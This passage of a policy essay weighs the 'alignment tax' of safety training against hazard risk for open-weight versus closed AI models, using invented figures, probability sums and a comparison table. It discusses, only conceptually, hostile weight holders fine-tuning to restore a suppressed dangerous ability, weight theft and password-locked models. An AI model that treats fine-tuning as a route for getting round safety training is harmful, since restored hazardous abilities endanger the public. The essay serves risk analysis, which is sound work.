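For an alignment tax, the number of people matters a great deal. The tax is what intended users lose, so a fair figure for all of them is an average. A hazard can come from one person. The European Commission's code recognises this when it describes systemic risks as ones that a small number of actors can trigger, with disproportionate effects. The two calculations are

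*average loss = sum over all groups of (share of users in the group × residual loss for that group)*

*hazard score = the highest score that any plausible attacker can reach*

These formulas are an inference from the purposes of the two accounts. None of the frameworks sets them side by side.

In the invented example, safety training had lowered the benign score by 20 points, and $1,000 of elicitation reduced the loss to 4. Suppose the elicitation requires the weights. Of the model's users, 95% can only send prompts and recover nothing, while 5% hold the weights and each spend $1,000. Then

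*average loss = 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 4 = 19.2 points*

The 5% have almost no effect on the average. But if one of them is hostile and spends the same $1,000 on the hazardous ability, the hazard score is 58 and the hazard is present, even though the developer has incurred nearly the whole alignment tax.

With a million users, giving the weights to one more person lowers the average loss by 0.000016 points, but it can be enough to change the hazard verdict. To bring the average down to 10 points this way, the developer would have to give the weights to 62.5% of users, and all of them would have to do the fine-tuning.

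The number of weight holders does affect how likely it is that one of them is hostile. If each has an independent chance of one in 100,000 of being both willing and able to misuse the model, the chance that at least one of 50,000 will do so is

*1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 39%*

For 500 weight holders, it is about 0.5%. This favours giving wider access to a small, vetted group, which the EU code lists among its examples of safety measures. For a model that anyone can download, the calculation is too optimistic because its downloaders aren't a random sample. People who want to misuse a model have a particular reason to look for one they can modify.

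Averaging the hazard in the same way as the tax would be misleading. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone steals the weights of a closed model and raises its hazard score from 10 to 58. The average score is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 58, or about 11, which is far below the threshold of 50. But the actual score will be either 10 or 58, so the developer has to decide whether a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold is acceptable.

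The relevant attacker is a person or group that could get dangerous help from the model and couldn't easily manage without it. This isn't always the most capable attacker. A state weapons laboratory could elicit more than anyone else, but it has its own experts and may gain little from the model. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from the model with the tools available in 2021, so it judges the difference the model makes.

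Reporting only the average loss of 19.2 points leaves out that most people lose 20 points and a few lose 4. A developer might also weight people by how much they use the model, or count a hospital's loss more heavily than a hobbyist's. These choices can change the reported tax considerably without changing anyone's access.

### When someone restores the ability for everyone

Weight holders can share useful repairs as well as dangerous ones. Suppose one of them runs a hosting company, restores the benign ability and offers the repaired model to the public. If half of the people who can only send prompts switch to it, 47.5% of all users still lose 20 points and 52.5% lose 4:

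*average loss = 0.475 × 20 + 0.525 × 4 = 11.6 points*

In terms of the alignment tax, the best argument for releasing weights is that a few skilled people can improve the model for many others, including in languages or subjects that the developer neglected. The 5% figure therefore understates what open weights can do for users. The hazard remains, because the hosting company's repair doesn't stop another weight holder from restoring the dangerous ability.

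The developer can get a better result by keeping the weights private and doing the repair itself. If it spends the $1,000 on the benign ability alone and gives everyone the repaired version, the average loss is 4 points. With a million users, the repair costs a tenth of a cent per user. Users can still only send prompts, so the hazard score stays at 10 and the hazard is absent.

| Who holds the weights | Average loss on the benign test | Best hazard score outside the company |
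|---|---|---|
| 5% of users, each repairing their own copy | 19.2 | 58 |
| 5% of users, one of whom hosts a repaired version that half of the rest adopt | 11.6 | 58 |
| The developer alone, which repairs the model for everyone | 4 | 10, or 58 if the weights leak |

The last row assumes that the developer can restore the benign ability without restoring the hazardous one, which was often not possible in the password-locked models. If the repair also raised the hazard score to 52, the people sending prompts would have the dangerous ability without stealing anything.

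It also assumes that the developer will repair the lost abilities. A company has commercial reasons to repair abilities that many customers pay for, but it may see little profit in restoring a model's command of a minority language or its knowledge of a rare disease. Users could make those repairs themselves if they had the weights. If the developer withholds the weights for safety reasons, some of those users will bear a loss that nobody is working to reduce, and an average over all users may not show it.
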